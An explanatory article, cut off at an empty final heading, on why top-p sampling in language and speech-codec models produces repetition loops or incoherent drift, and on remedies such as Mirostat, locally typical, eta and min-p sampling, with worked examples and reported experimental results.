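# Repetition and instability in top-p sampling of autoregressive token models, and the remedies

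## What is top-p sampling, and what are the two ways it can fail?

Top-p sampling, or nucleus sampling, is a way for a generative model to choose the next item in a sequence. At each step it discards the least probable candidates and draws at random from the rest. The setting p, a number between 0 and 1, determines how much of the model's probability the remaining candidates hold. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Holtzman, Buys and colleagues, 2019) introduced the method for text, and it is now a common setting in software that runs language models. Some speech systems use it too, because they produce sound as a series of discrete symbols, much as a language model produces words. The output can repeat endlessly when p is low, while a high p allows improbable choices from which the output may not recover.

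### From context to token

The models in question are autoregressive, which means that they predict each item from all the items before it. The items are tokens, and they come from a fixed vocabulary. In a text model a token is a word or a piece of a word, and the vocabulary runs to tens of thousands of entries. The probability of a whole sequence is a product with one factor per token:

$$P(x_1 \dots x_n) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} P(x_i \mid x_1 \dots x_{i-1})$$

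At each step, the model uses the context to compute a raw score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. A sampler then picks one token and appends it to the context, and the process repeats until the sampler picks a special end token or the output reaches a length limit. Each picked token stays in the context, so a bad choice can affect every later prediction.

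A vocabulary of four tokens is enough to show how the different samplers work. Suppose the logits for A, B, C and D are 2.00, 1.21, 0.48 and 0.07. Their exponentials are about 7.39, 3.35, 1.62 and 1.07, which add up to 13.43, and dividing each by that total gives probabilities of 0.55, 0.25, 0.12 and 0.08.

Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, here A. Pure sampling draws from the full distribution, so D comes up 8% of the time. Most practical settings lie between these two, either reshaping the distribution or removing tokens from it.

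Temperature reshapes it. The sampler divides every logit by a number t before applying softmax:

$$P(x = v) = \frac{\exp(u_v/t)}{\sum_{w}\exp(u_w/t)}$$

where $u_v$ is the logit of token v. Values of t below 1 concentrate probability on the likeliest tokens, and values above 1 spread it out. At t = 0.5 the effect is to square each probability and rescale, which lifts A from 0.55 to 0.78 and pushes D down from 0.08 to 0.02. D is now rare but still possible, and that is true at any temperature above zero.

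Truncation sets the probability of some tokens to exactly zero. The simplest form is top-k sampling, which keeps the k most probable tokens and rescales their probabilities to sum to one. *Hierarchical Neural Story Generation* (Fan, Lewis and Dauphin, 2018) used it to generate stories, sampling each word from the ten most probable. However, k is fixed, while the number of reasonable next tokens varies with the context. A small k excludes most of the reasonable tokens when there are hundreds, and a large k admits bad ones when there are only one or two. Rescaling then makes those bad tokens more probable than they were under the model. Holtzman and colleagues designed top-p to avoid this problem.

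### The top-p rule

Top-p fixes the amount of probability to keep and lets the number of tokens vary. Given a threshold p, the sampler looks for the smallest set of tokens $V^{(p)}$ whose total probability reaches it:

$$\sum_{x \in V^{(p)}} P(x \mid x_1 \dots x_{i-1}) \ge p$$

The tokens in the set have a total probability p′, which can exceed p. The sampler divides each of their probabilities by p′ so that they add up to 1, and gives every other token zero. *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?* (Chen and Wang, 2026) states the same selection rule token by token, which is often easier to apply: a token stays if the probabilities of all strictly more probable tokens add up to less than p.

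The running totals in the example are 0.55, 0.80, 0.92 and 1.00. With p = 0.9, the third token carries the total past the threshold, so top-p sampling keeps A, B and C and drops D. Dividing by 0.92 raises A's probability from 0.55 to about 0.60. With p = 0.5, A alone exceeds the threshold, so it is the only token kept. Its rescaled probability is 1, and the draw is no longer random.

| Sampler | A | B | C | D |
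|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pure sampling | 0.55 | 0.25 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| Temperature 0.5 | 0.78 | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| Top-k, k = 2 | 0.69 | 0.31 | 0 | 0 |
| Top-p, p = 0.9 | 0.60 | 0.27 | 0.13 | 0 |
| Top-p, p = 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Greedy decoding | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last two rows are identical, but only for this distribution. If the model had given A a probability of 0.30, top-p 0.5 would have kept at least one other token. Top-p with a small p is therefore the same as greedy decoding when the model is confident, but it still samples when the model is not. In the text model that Holtzman and colleagues studied, the number of tokens kept tended to range from one to about a thousand.

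Rescaling raises each surviving token's probability by a factor of at most 1/p, or about 1.11 for top-p 0.9, because p′ is never smaller than p. Top-k has no such limit, because the k survivors may hold nearly all of the probability at one step and very little at the next.

Software departs from the formula in small ways that matter at the extremes. Taken literally, the formula gives an empty set at p = 0, leaving no token to sample. The Python code in llm-samplers' *Source code for llm_samplers.top_p* sorts the probabilities, computes the running totals, removes every token whose total exceeds p, and then always restores the first token, so p = 0 gives greedy decoding. The code is also slightly stricter than the published rule because it drops the token that crosses the threshold. At p = 0.9, it would keep only A and B.

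The same settings can also give different results in different programs, because programs differ in whether they truncate before or after applying temperature. Chen and Wang point out that llama.cpp, a program for running open models on one's own machine, truncates first by default, while the widely used transformers library applies temperature first. With top-p 0.75 and temperature 0.5 in the example, truncating first keeps both A and B. Applying temperature first raises A's probability to 0.78, so only A survives.

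Developers of open models often publish recommended sampling settings. For the reasoning mode of its Qwen3 models, Qwen advises temperature 0.6, top-p 0.95 and top-k 20, and warns that greedy decoding can cause "endless repetitions". DeepSeek recommends a temperature between 0.5 and 0.7 for its R1 models to prevent "endless repetitions or incoherent outputs", a phrase that covers both failures. Users cannot always choose these settings. According to OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to many companies' models, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 ignores temperature, top-p and top-k.

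### How speech becomes tokens

These rules also apply to tokens that aren't words. To use them for speech, a system must convert sound into a sequence of discrete tokens and back. It can do this with a neural audio codec, a compressor that learns from data how to compress sound. The speech model VALL-E 2, developed largely at Microsoft, uses a codec named EnCodec (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2024).

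Défossez, Copet and colleagues (2022), in *High Fidelity Neural Audio Compression*, built EnCodec from three parts. An encoder network converts audio at 24,000 samples per second into 75 lists of numbers per second, each covering about 13 milliseconds. A quantizer replaces each list with the closest entry in a learned table, the codebook, so that a single index can represent it. A decoder network turns the entries back into a waveform. The indices are called codec codes, and an autoregressive model can process them like any other tokens.

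One code per time step would be far too coarse. *SoundStream* (2021), which describes an earlier codec of the same design, gives the arithmetic. At 6,000 bits a second and 75 steps a second, each step has 80 bits, and a single codebook using all of them would need 2⁸⁰ entries. The codec therefore quantizes in stages. The first codebook captures the step roughly, and each later one encodes the error that remains. Eight codebooks of 1,024 entries provide the same 80 bits, ten from each. VALL-E 2 uses this configuration, so every 13 milliseconds of speech becomes eight codes.

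Only the first of the eight codebooks matters for the samplers discussed here. *Neural Codec Language Models are Zero-Shot Text to Speech Synthesizers* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) introduced the original VALL-E, which was designed to imitate a voice from a three-second recording. One model generates the first code of every step autoregressively, given the text and the recording. Another model then fills in the other seven codebooks by greedy decoding, one codebook at a time and each for the whole utterance at once. VALL-E 2 divides the work the same way. Errors in the first code are the most serious because that code carries most of the sound and the later ones only refine it.

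Even one code per step makes a long sequence. Ten seconds of speech takes 750 first codes. A person reading aloud at 150 words a minute says 25 words in that time, so the model makes roughly 30 successive draws for each word, where a text model would make one or two. *RubatoCodec* (2026) cites more recent speech tokenizers that run at 12.5 steps a second, which would reduce the same ten seconds to 125 positions, or about five per word.

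The codec sets the length of the sequence by issuing codes at a fixed rate, even during a pause or a held vowel, when the sound barely changes. At EnCodec's rate, a half-second silence takes 37 or 38 steps, and a run of identical or nearly identical codes may represent it correctly. Some newer codecs merge such redundant steps and use their tokens where the signal is changing, an approach that *Interpreting and Evaluating Dynamic-Rate Speech Codec Boundaries* (2026) examines. VALL-E 2 uses EnCodec without this merging. A sampler for these codes therefore cannot treat every repeated token as a fault, so faulty repetition is harder to identify in speech than in prose, where the same word ten times in a row is almost always wrong.

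### Loops and drift

In a loop, the model produces the same span of tokens repeatedly without a break. Chen and Wang write the context as some opening text followed by n complete copies of a unit of L tokens, with the model partway through the next copy. The unit may be a paragraph, a phrase or a single token.

Holtzman and colleagues give a well-known example in text. They prompted GPT-2 Large, OpenAI's 2019 language model, with a short news item about English-speaking unicorns in the Andes, and decoded with beam search, which tracks several candidate continuations at once and returns the most probable. The output named the Universidad Nacional Autónoma de México as the researchers' institution, then repeated the name until the text ended. Top-p sampling with a small p can fail for the same reason, because it also stays close to the most probable tokens. Sampling alone does not prevent loops.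 When the same researchers sampled with top-k 40 and temperature 0.7, a common combination at the time, a story about a dead whale circled back to the fishermen who had found it off the coast of Bundaberg.

This problem persists after seven years of progress. Chen and Wang report that open models can still repeat a line until they reach their token limit, including in the middle of reasoning or structured data.

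In speech, the most common unit may be silence. Chen and colleagues note that greedy decoding in VALL-E keeps generating silence codes, so the voice stops while the model continues to generate. For the first half second, this output is indistinguishable from a legitimate pause, and it becomes a loop only when it goes on too long. Top-p sampling can also prolong the silence. If the end token were D in the four-token example, top-p 0.9 would remove it, and the utterance could not end at that step.

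Drift is the opposite failure, in which the output gradually stops making sense or departs from the request after the sampler draws improbable tokens. Given the unicorn prompt and pure sampling, GPT-2 Large produced talking cattle named "Bolivian Cavalleros" and a professor who quoted them as saying, "Lunch, marge." Holtzman and colleagues attribute drift to the "unreliable tail", the tens of thousands of tokens that each have a tiny probability but together receive more than they should. Each of these tokens is unlikely at a given step, but the chance of drawing one grows over many steps. If every step had the same probabilities as the four-token example, pure sampling would have a 57 percent chance of drawing D at least once in ten draws.

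One odd token need not ruin a text, but the model must continue from a context that contains the mistake. Fan, Lewis and Dauphin had already observed that a model does not see such mistakes in training, where the context is always text that a person wrote. Its next predictions are therefore less reliable, so it samples odd tokens more often and the output moves further from the prompt.

In speech synthesis, Wang and colleagues found that VALL-E sometimes left words unclear, skipped them or repeated them. They attributed this mainly to text and sound falling out of alignment, which nothing in the model's design prevents. Chen and colleagues later suggested that random sampling makes VALL-E less robust when it generates only one version of an utterance. Both explanations may be right, since sampling an improbable code could cause the misalignment.

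Wang and colleagues chose sampling for VALL-E because beam search could send the model into an infinite loop. Chen and colleagues later wrote that random sampling, their name for pure sampling, can make VALL-E's output unstable, while nucleus sampling with a small top-p may loop forever. Generating several versions and keeping the best one eases the problem but multiplies the computation. Chen and colleagues designed repetition-aware sampling to get the stability of a small top-p in a single attempt, without the looping.

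## What happens to the output as top-p is lowered or raised?

Lowering top-p makes the output more repetitive, and raising it makes the output less coherent. Holtzman and colleagues measured both effects in the 2019 experiments that introduced the method. They gave GPT-2 Large the opening of a web document, at most 40 tokens long, and let it continue until it produced the end token or reached 200 tokens. They generated 5,000 passages for each decoding method and compared them with human text from the same collection.

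A passage counted as repetitive if it ended with a phrase of at least two tokens that occurred three or more times. This strict test detects only loops that are still running when the passage stops. It misses loops that ended earlier and any that would have started after the 200th token.

The researchers also computed the perplexity of each text, which measures how hard its tokens are for the model to predict:

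$$\mathrm{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log P(x_i \mid x_1 \dots x_{i-1})\right)$$

A perplexity of 12 means the tokens were, on average, as hard to predict as a choice among 12 equally likely options. Human text has a moderate perplexity, so a good decoding method should produce text with a similar perplexity rather than the lowest possible one.

| Method | Passages ending in repetition | Perplexity |
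|---|---|---|
| Human text | 0.28% | 12.38 |
| Greedy decoding | 73.66% | 1.50 |
| Beam search, 16 candidates | 28.94% | 1.48 |
| Top-k 40, temperature 0.7 | 8.86% | 3.48 |
| Top-k 40 | 0.78% | 6.88 |
| Temperature 0.9 | 0.66% | 10.25 |
| Top-p 0.95 | 0.36% | 13.13 |
| Top-k 640 | 0.28% | 13.82 |
| Pure sampling | 0.22% | 22.73 |

Greedy decoding ended in repetition in almost three quarters of the passages. Beam search's lower rate overstates its advantage, because wider beams produced shorter texts, which had less room to repeat. With 64 or more candidates, GPT-2 Large tended to stop immediately after the prompt. The repetition rates of top-p 0.95 and human text differed by about four passages in 5,000, which is too small a gap to mean much.

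### How repetition grows at low settings

The low repetition rate at top-p 0.95 does not hold at smaller values of p. Holtzman and colleagues found that every sampler repeated itself when its setting was too low. A sampler with a very low setting behaves almost like greedy decoding. Temperatures below 0.9 severely increased repetition. The researchers noted that people usually set top-p between 0.9 and 1, where its repetition rate is close to that of human text.

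A similar pattern appears in Llama-3.2-3B, a small open model from Meta that is newer than GPT-2. In *How Sampling Affects the Detectability of Machine-written texts*, Dubois, Yvon and Piantanida (2025) used it to generate up to 512 tokens from each of 2,000 prompts. They were studying software that detects machine-written text, and they measured vocabulary rather than loops. One of their measures is the average number of words before the share of distinct words in the current stretch of text falls below 72%. A loop lowers this number quickly, but a narrow vocabulary also lowers it.

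| Setting | Words before variety falls below 72% | Perplexity | Average length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-p 0.3 | 24 | 3.3 | 471 |
| Top-p 0.5 | 29 | 2.7 | 442 |
| Top-p 0.7 | 37 | 3.9 | 398 |
| Top-p 0.8 | 51 | 6.5 | 384 |
| Top-p 0.9 | 70 | 10.4 | 376 |
| Top-p 0.95 | 84 | 19.1 | 372 |
| Pure sampling | 121 | 38.1 | 376 |
| Human text | 95 | 14.3 | 389 |

Variety falls steadily as p is lowered, and the text does not suddenly become repetitive at any one value. At top-p 0.3, variety is about a quarter of the human level. Outputs also get longer as p falls, and at 0.3 their average length is close to the 512-token limit. This may be because more texts get stuck in loops and fail to stop, but Dubois and colleagues did not count loops, and length alone is not enough to show it.

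### Why high settings cause drift

Pure sampling has the lowest repetition rate in the GPT-2 results, slightly below that of human text, but its perplexity is nearly twice the human value. If the model's probabilities matched human writing exactly, text sampled from them would have about the same perplexity as human text. Holtzman and colleagues concluded that the model drew too many unlikely tokens, which created contexts from which it could not return to normal writing.

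Human judgments also favored some truncation. The researchers combined readers' ratings of how typical each text seemed with the model's probabilities, and tested how well a classifier could use both to separate human from machine text. Top-p 0.95 scored 0.97 and pure sampling scored 0.67, where higher is better. To compute these scores, they had to mix a little of the full distribution back into the truncated samplers, because the measure otherwise gives almost zero to any method that rules tokens out.

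The unlikely tokens come from the unreliable tail of the distribution. Hewitt, Manning and Liang (2022), in *Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing*, explained why a well-trained model would have such a tail. Training penalizes the model by −log P for each token that actually occurs, and this penalty approaches infinity as P approaches zero. A model that cannot be certain which tokens are impossible therefore does better by giving every token a little probability. They represented the result as a mixture:

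$$P_{\text{model}} = \lambda P_{\text{true}} + (1-\lambda)Q$$

In this formula, Q is a nearly uniform distribution over the vocabulary, and λ is close to 1. If the vocabulary has 50,000 tokens and Q has a weight of 1%, Q adds only about 0.0000002 to each token's probability, but pure sampling still draws from Q once every hundred steps on average. The mixture is an idealization, but it shows the purpose of truncation, which is to remove the probability Q added while keeping the tokens that are possible under the true distribution.

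Hewitt and colleagues used a much simpler model, which predicts each word from the preceding four, to show how much damage one such draw can do. They mixed its predictions with a uniform distribution and sampled from the result. The text was locally sensible until the sampler drew a word that had never followed the previous four in the training data. The next context contained a sequence absent from the training data, so the sampler could draw only from the uniform part, and the output became a string of unrelated words. A neural model also has to continue from the odd token, but it can generalize to new contexts, so it may recover or decline more gradually.

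The risk grows quickly with the length of the output. If bad tokens have a total probability of 1% at every step, the chance of avoiding them for n steps is 0.99ⁿ. Ten seconds of speech at the codec rate used by VALL-E 2 takes 750 draws:

$$0.99^{750} \approx 0.0005$$

Only about one utterance in 1,900 would contain no bad token. The same roughly 25 words might take 35 tokens as text, with about a 70% chance that none would be bad. The speech model would have even a 50% chance only if the total probability of bad tokens stayed below 0.1% per step.

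This calculation assumes a constant risk and doesn't measure how much harm each bad token does. A single bad token lasts about 13 milliseconds and may be inaudible, but 750 draws give many chances for an error that changes the tokens after it.

Top-p can remove this risk in the ideal case. If the bad tokens are the least probable ones and together hold 1% of the probability, top-p 0.95 excludes all of them, since the better tokens reach the threshold first. It may also exclude good tokens holding up to another 4%. Several later methods try to separate good tokens from bad ones more accurately.

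### Mirostat and the two traps

Mirostat adjusts its cut-off during generation to keep the output at a chosen level of predictability. Basu, Ramachandran and colleagues (2020) developed it after finding that both failures can get worse as a text gets longer. They measured each token's surprise as −log₂ P, where P is the probability the model assigned to the token. Surprise is close to zero bits when P is near 1 and large when P is small. Using the smallest GPT-2, they generated ten 900-token continuations of the same passage at each setting and tracked the average surprise.

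At low values of k and p, average surprise fell as the text continued and repetition increased, which the researchers call the boredom trap. High values led to the confusion trap, in which surprise kept rising and the text lost coherence. Some intermediate settings avoided both, but finding them required trial and error. The 200-token passages in the earlier experiments may therefore understate how badly a poor setting behaves over a long output.

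One of their samples shows the boredom trap. With top-p 0.4, GPT-2 continued a passage about Claude Shannon and Alan Turing by writing that Turing's work on a cipher was based on an algorithm used by the German navy's "famous E-2". It then repeated the sentence until the 200-token limit. The sample averaged 1.5 bits per token, compared with 5.3 for the human continuation.

The simpler of the two main versions of Mirostat works as follows:

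1. Choose a target surprise τ, and start with a limit μ equal to 2τ.
2. Remove every token whose surprise exceeds μ, rescale the rest and draw one.
3. Subtract τ from the surprise of the drawn token to get an error e.
4. Replace μ with μ − ηe, where η is a learning rate, and repeat for the next token.

The four-token vocabulary from the previous section, with probabilities of 0.55, 0.25, 0.12 and 0.08, illustrates the feedback. The tokens' surprises are 0.86, 2.00, 3.06 and 3.64 bits. With a target of 1.5 bits, the initial limit is 3, so the sampler keeps A and B. If it draws A and the learning rate is 0.5, the limit rises to 3.32 because A was 0.64 bits below the target, and C becomes available at the next step. The sampler therefore allows more tokens after a run of predictable ones and fewer after a surprising one.

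This version makes no assumption about token frequencies, so Basu and colleagues suggested that it could control other generative models that produce sequences. Their main version assumes that word frequencies follow Zipf's law, under which a word's frequency is roughly inversely proportional to its rank. That assumption is reasonable for words but may not hold for codec codes.

In these experiments, the share of repeated tokens from a given model depended on the average surprise of the text, and hardly at all on whether top-k, top-p, temperature or Mirostat was used. Longer repeated sequences nearly disappeared once the average passed about 2.5 to 3 bits. Larger GPT-2 models repeated slightly less at the same average surprise. Much of the apparent difference between samplers may therefore come from how predictable their usual settings make the text.

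Human ratings support the same conclusion. Forty-three participants rated 300-token continuations of the Shannon passage with average surprises of 2.5, 3, 4 and 5 bits. They preferred the texts at 3 bits, and more than half mistook these for human writing. Top-p and Mirostat received similar ratings at each level, but the researchers had to try several values of p to match the averages, such as 0.56 for 2.5 bits and 0.65 for 3 bits. Mirostat therefore made the average easier to control but didn't produce better text at the same average. The test used only one passage, so the preference for 3 bits may not generalize to others.

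Mirostat can still produce repetitive text if its target is too low. With a target of 1.8 bits, it produced a text in which three sentences began by explaining who was to conduct "the project". Raising top-p also may not end an established loop. It makes other tokens available but does not increase their probability under the model, so the sampler may keep drawing the token that continues the loop.

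### Locally typical sampling

Another approach is to ask how surprising a token ought to be in its particular context. Meister, Pimentel and colleagues (2022), in *Locally Typical Sampling*, started from research suggesting that people avoid words that carry much more or much less information than expected. A model's expected surprise at a given step is the entropy of its distribution:

$$H = -\sum_v P(v)\log P(v)$$

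The method ranks tokens by how close their surprisal is to H and keeps the closest ones until their total probability reaches a threshold τ, which plays the same role as p in top-p.

The entropy of the four-token distribution is about 1.63 bits. B's surprise of 2.00 bits is closest to that value, followed by A's at 0.86 bits. With τ = 0.2, locally typical sampling would keep only B, even though A is more than twice as probable. Top-p always keeps the most probable token, whereas locally typical sampling can exclude that token for being too predictable.

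Meister and colleagues tested locally typical sampling on stories from a version of GPT-2 Large trained further on story prompts. Their repetition score is the share of tokens that had already appeared in the recent text, averaged over windows of 16, 32 and 128 tokens. Human stories scored 0.28 because ordinary writing reuses many words. Locally typical sampling scored 0.30 or 0.31, depending on its setting, and Mirostat scored 0.34. Top-p scored 0.35 at p = 0.9 but 0.30 at p = 0.95, so it did just as well as locally typical sampling when p was well chosen. Readers' average ratings were between 4.09 and 4.15 out of 5 for all the samplers.

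The stronger result is that a poorly chosen setting tends to do less harm with locally typical sampling than with top-k or top-p. Many values of k and p produced excessive repetition in stories, while most values of τ gave scores close to the human level. Newer Llama results from Dubois and colleagues support this. When they lowered the threshold from 0.95 to 0.3, their measure of variety fell from 84 to 24 words for top-p, but only from 88 to 75 for locally typical sampling, with a dip to 53 in between.

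Locally typical sampling offers much less protection once a loop is well established. When the model is almost certain of the next token, the entropy and that token's surprise are both close to zero. The token that continues the loop is then both the most probable and the most typical choice. Meister and colleagues note that top-p and locally typical sampling keep the same tokens when only a few continuations are reasonable, and that sampling methods tend to fall into loops eventually.

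### Eta sampling

Eta sampling addresses a weakness of top-p at these confident steps. Hewitt and colleagues observed that GPT-2 Large gives "Trump" a probability of 0.96 when a document begins with "Donald". Top-p 0.95 then excludes every other continuation, although people write about many other Donalds. Top-p can exclude a token with a probability of 4%, which is very high in a vocabulary of 50,000, because a single more likely token already reaches the threshold.

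The method instead keeps each token whose own probability exceeds a threshold:

$$\eta = \min\left(\epsilon,\ \sqrt{\epsilon}\, e^{-H}\right)$$

H uses natural logarithms, and a typical value of ε is 0.0009. The threshold stays at 0.0009 when the model is fairly confident, so plausible alternatives to "Trump" survive. It falls only when the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among more than 33 equally likely tokens. With 1,000 such tokens, each has a probability of 0.001 and the threshold is 0.00003. A fixed threshold of 0.0009 would be only just low enough to keep them.

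Hewitt and colleagues reported that eta sampling was better than earlier truncation methods at breaking out of repetition, and that readers found its long documents more plausible. It may escape loops more often because it can keep alternatives that top-p removes. Suppose the token that continues a loop has a probability of 0.96. Top-p 0.95 leaves no alternative, whereas eta sampling can leave up to a 4% chance of drawing another token. If that chance stayed constant, the sampler would have up to a 56% chance of leaving the loop within 20 tokens. In practice the chance shrinks, because a phrase usually becomes more probable each time the model repeats it.

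In the Llama experiments, eta sampling with ε = 0.0001 produced almost as much variety as human text (93 words against 95), but with ε = 0.1 it produced much less (43 words). A higher ε removes more of the tail, but it also pushes the output back toward the most probable tokens.

### Min-p and the dispute over its evidence

Min-p sampling also uses the probability of each token separately, but it sets the threshold relative to the most probable one. *Turning Up the Heat* (2024) introduced the method, which keeps a token v if

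$$P(v) \ge m \cdot \max_w P(w)$$

where m is the chosen setting. With m = 0.2, the threshold for the four-token example is 0.2 × 0.55 = 0.11, so A, B and C remain. If the most probable token had a probability of only 0.10, the threshold would fall to 0.02 and many more tokens could survive. The aim is to permit variety when the model is uncertain without admitting the tail when it is confident.

The original evaluation of min-p found higher quality and diversity than with top-p, especially at high temperatures, where top-p's scores fell more sharply. Several open-source programs quickly adopted min-p. *Min-p, Max Exaggeration* (2025) disputes the evaluation's findings. It examines a newer human evaluation that compared min-p with top-p at 0.9 and 0.95 instead of 0.1 and 0.9. The new comparison was more realistic because top-p at 0.1 is close to greedy decoding.

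In the newer evaluation, min-p did better only under conditions, such as high temperature, where its scores were lower than those achievable at other settings. At a temperature of 1, people who wanted the best quality or diversity had no apparent reason to prefer min-p to top-p or pure sampling. Both sides' results are compatible with min-p tolerating high temperatures better, but the two sides disagree about whether this is useful when a lower temperature gives better text.

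This dispute is about quality and diversity rather than loops, and it offers little support for using min-p against repetition. Min-p becomes stricter as the model becomes more confident. Eta sampling does the opposite for plausible alternatives, and escaping a loop would also require the opposite.

### Repetition that sampling settings barely change

A better cut-off may have little effect if the model tends to return to the same content. *VIDEOSTF* (Cao, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested ten video-description models on 10,000 videos and counted a description as repetitive if any sequence of five tokens occurred more than once. Under greedy decoding, the share of repetitive descriptions ranged from 3% to 91%, depending on the model and the number of video frames it received.

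ShareGPT4Video repeated itself in 82% of its descriptions when given 32 frames. Changing the temperature or top-p altered the wording but hardly changed the repetition rate. Top-k sampling reduced repetition somewhat more, though the effect was still limited. These results appear to conflict with the sharp differences that Holtzman and colleagues found in GPT-2.

Part of the explanation is that the two tests define repetition differently. GPT-2's output counted as repetitive only if it ended with the same phrase three times, whereas a video description needed only to repeat a five-token sequence anywhere, such as by mentioning "the man in the white shirt" in two sentences. Cao and colleagues did find some descriptions that repeated a sentence until they reached the token limit, but most of the repetition was milder. Sampling more freely can prevent a word-for-word loop but still produce a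 description that reuses the same phrases.

The content of the videos also affected repetition. The repeated phrases mostly re-identified people, objects or places, often by color or clothing. In one description of two puppies, a model used the phrase "in the corner, facing each other" five times while alternating between the same few events. When the researchers gave the same model 16 copies of one frame, its repetition rate was 30%, compared with 68% for 16 different frames. The model therefore repeated itself more when it could describe the same things again across a series of different frames, and repetitive images were not the main cause.

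Some of this behavior may come from training. The captions used to train two of the models averaged 1,055 words, and the phrase "continues to" appeared 41,688 times in 20,000 of them. These models gave the end token an average probability of only 0.019 over the last 50 tokens of their descriptions, which suggests that they had learned to keep writing after covering the contents of a clip. The evidence is observational, however, and repetitive captions cannot be the whole explanation, because another model, Molmo2-8B, repeated itself in 69% of its descriptions despite being trained on the least repetitive of the six caption collections that Cao and colleagues examined.

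A repetition penalty, which makes tokens less likely once they have appeared, had a much larger effect than the sampling settings. It reduced ShareGPT4Video's repetition rate from 82% to 56% at a strength of 1.1 and to 27% at 1.2. In another model, the strongest penalty tested reduced repetition from 61% to 10%, but an automatic score of how well the descriptions matched the videos fell by 5.5%.

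## What makes a model start repeating itself?

A sampler can follow a loop only if the model assigns enough probability to the repeated tokens. Sampling settings affect how often the sampler follows a loop, but they don't explain why a model would assign high probability to text it has already produced. Researchers have proposed three main explanations: the model may fall back on easy steps because it learned its task imperfectly, it may have learned to repeat from its training data, or language itself may contain too many words that lead back to the same few words.

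Many loops depend on the one or two tokens chosen where they begin. In *FOCUS & RePAIR*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) generated 1,000 passages with a Llama model and located the point where each loop began. They changed the first two tokens there, choosing only from the model's two most probable candidates, and let the model continue. Under greedy decoding, the share of passages dominated by one repeated phrase fell from 26.6% to 10.8%. With top-p 0.9 it fell from 5.9% to 0.7%, but this is weaker evidence because a fresh random draw would have avoided some of those loops anyway.

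### Hard steps and easy steps

*Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (Pipis, Garg and colleagues, 2025) attributes loops to errors in learning. The study tested reasoning models, which write out long chains of working before they answer, on 60 problems from the 2024 and 2025 editions of AIME, an American high-school mathematics contest. Each model answered every problem 20 times at each of six temperatures from 0 (greedy decoding) to 1, with a limit of 30,000 tokens.

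An answer counted as looping if some sequence of 30 tokens appeared in it at least 20 times. The test is strict to avoid flagging harmless repetition. A looser test, which required only 10 tokens repeated 10 times, flagged 49% of the answers from the model QwQ-32B instead of 4%. The researchers read answers that only the looser test had flagged, and nearly all were harmless, such as a solution that kept reusing one formula.

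| Model | Looping answers under greedy decoding |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 76% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 49% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 37% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 54% |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 43% |
| OpenThinker3-1.5B | 30% |
| OpenThinker3-7B | 10% |
| QwQ-32B | 4% |

The last three rows are the most informative because the OpenThinker3 models learned from text that QwQ-32B wrote. Training one model, the student, on the output of another, the teacher, is called distillation. A student that reproduced its teacher's probabilities exactly would loop as often as the teacher. OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 30% of its answers and QwQ-32B in 4%, so the student must have learned some of those probabilities wrongly.

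Models also looped more on harder problems. OpenThinker3-1.5B looped on 51% of its attempts at the hardest problems and 13% at the easiest. The Phi-4 models were the exception and looped more on easy problems. They often found the answer and then endlessly repeated sentences such as "We'll produce answer in plain text."

To explain how a learning error becomes a loop, Pipis and colleagues consider n equally common situations, each with its own correct next step. In the training text, the correct step follows with probability 1 − p. With probability p, the text instead takes an easy step that is the same in every situation, such as restating a known fact. Now suppose that the student cannot tell the n situations apart. It has to use a single distribution for all of them, with probability $q_0$ for the easy step and $q_i$ for each of the n hard steps. Its average training loss is

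$$\ell = -p\log q_0 - \frac{1-p}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log q_i$$

The probabilities must add up to 1. Minimizing the loss under that constraint, with a Lagrange multiplier μ, gives

$$\frac{p}{q_0} = \mu, \qquad \frac{1-p}{n\,q_i} = \mu$$

Adding up the probabilities shows that μ = 1, and therefore

$$q_0 = p, \qquad q_i = \frac{1-p}{n}$$

The easy step keeps its full probability p, while the n hard steps split the remaining 1 − p. With p = 0.3 and n = 5, the teacher gives the correct step a probability of 0.7 and the easy step 0.3. The student gives the easy step 0.3 but each hard step only 0.14, so greedy decoding takes the easy step. This happens whenever n exceeds (1 − p)/p, which is about 2.3 here, so three indistinguishable situations would be enough.

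An easy step causes a loop if it brings the model back to the same decision. For example, restating a fact makes no progress on the problem, so the same decision comes up again.

A small top-p makes the problem worse in this example. Top-p 0.3 would keep only the easy step. Top-p 0.5 would keep the easy step and two of the five hard ones, assuming tiny differences break the ties. Rescaling would then raise the easy step's probability from 0.30 to 0.52, and the sampler would remove the correct step three times out of five.

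### Loops in a maze with one hard turn

Pipis and colleagues tested this idea by training small transformers to navigate star-shaped graphs. In each graph, a start node leads to a central root, and five paths run from the root to five endpoints. The model receives a list of the connections and the endpoint to reach. In the training examples, a walk moves toward the goal with probability 0.7 at each step and jumps back to the start with probability 0.3. The only hard choice is at the root, because every other node has a single way forward.

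If the model couldn't identify the right path, it should give each of the five paths a probability of about 0.14 and the jump back 0.3. Greedy decoding would then bounce between the start and the root. With longer paths, the trained model largely did this and reached the goal in only 5.5% of cases, whereas guessing a path would have succeeded in 20%. With shorter paths, the model learned the correct turn, didn't loop, and had nearly perfect accuracy.

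Shrinking the network made it loop again even on short paths. Under greedy decoding, a 12-layer model never returned from the root to the start, while a two-layer model did so about 10 times per walk and a one-layer model 53 times. A step can therefore be hard because training fails to find the solution or because the network is too small to represent it. These results come from models the researchers retrained after a reader noticed a bug in how padding tokens were handled, and the main conclusions did not change.

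The graph is far simpler than a mathematics problem, but one of the AIME answers shows a similar pattern. The problem involved pairing twelve letters to make two-letter words, and OpenThinker3-1.5B kept restating that each word was a pair in alphabetical order. Pipis and colleagues cut the answer off where the final loop began and sampled 50 continuations each from the student and the teacher at temperature 0.7. They used GPT-5 to check for an insight needed to solve the problem, and it found such an insight in 34 of the teacher's continuations but only one of the student's. As the theory predicts, the student gave too little probability to continuations that made progress, though this is a single problem scored by another model.

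### Making the same mistake again

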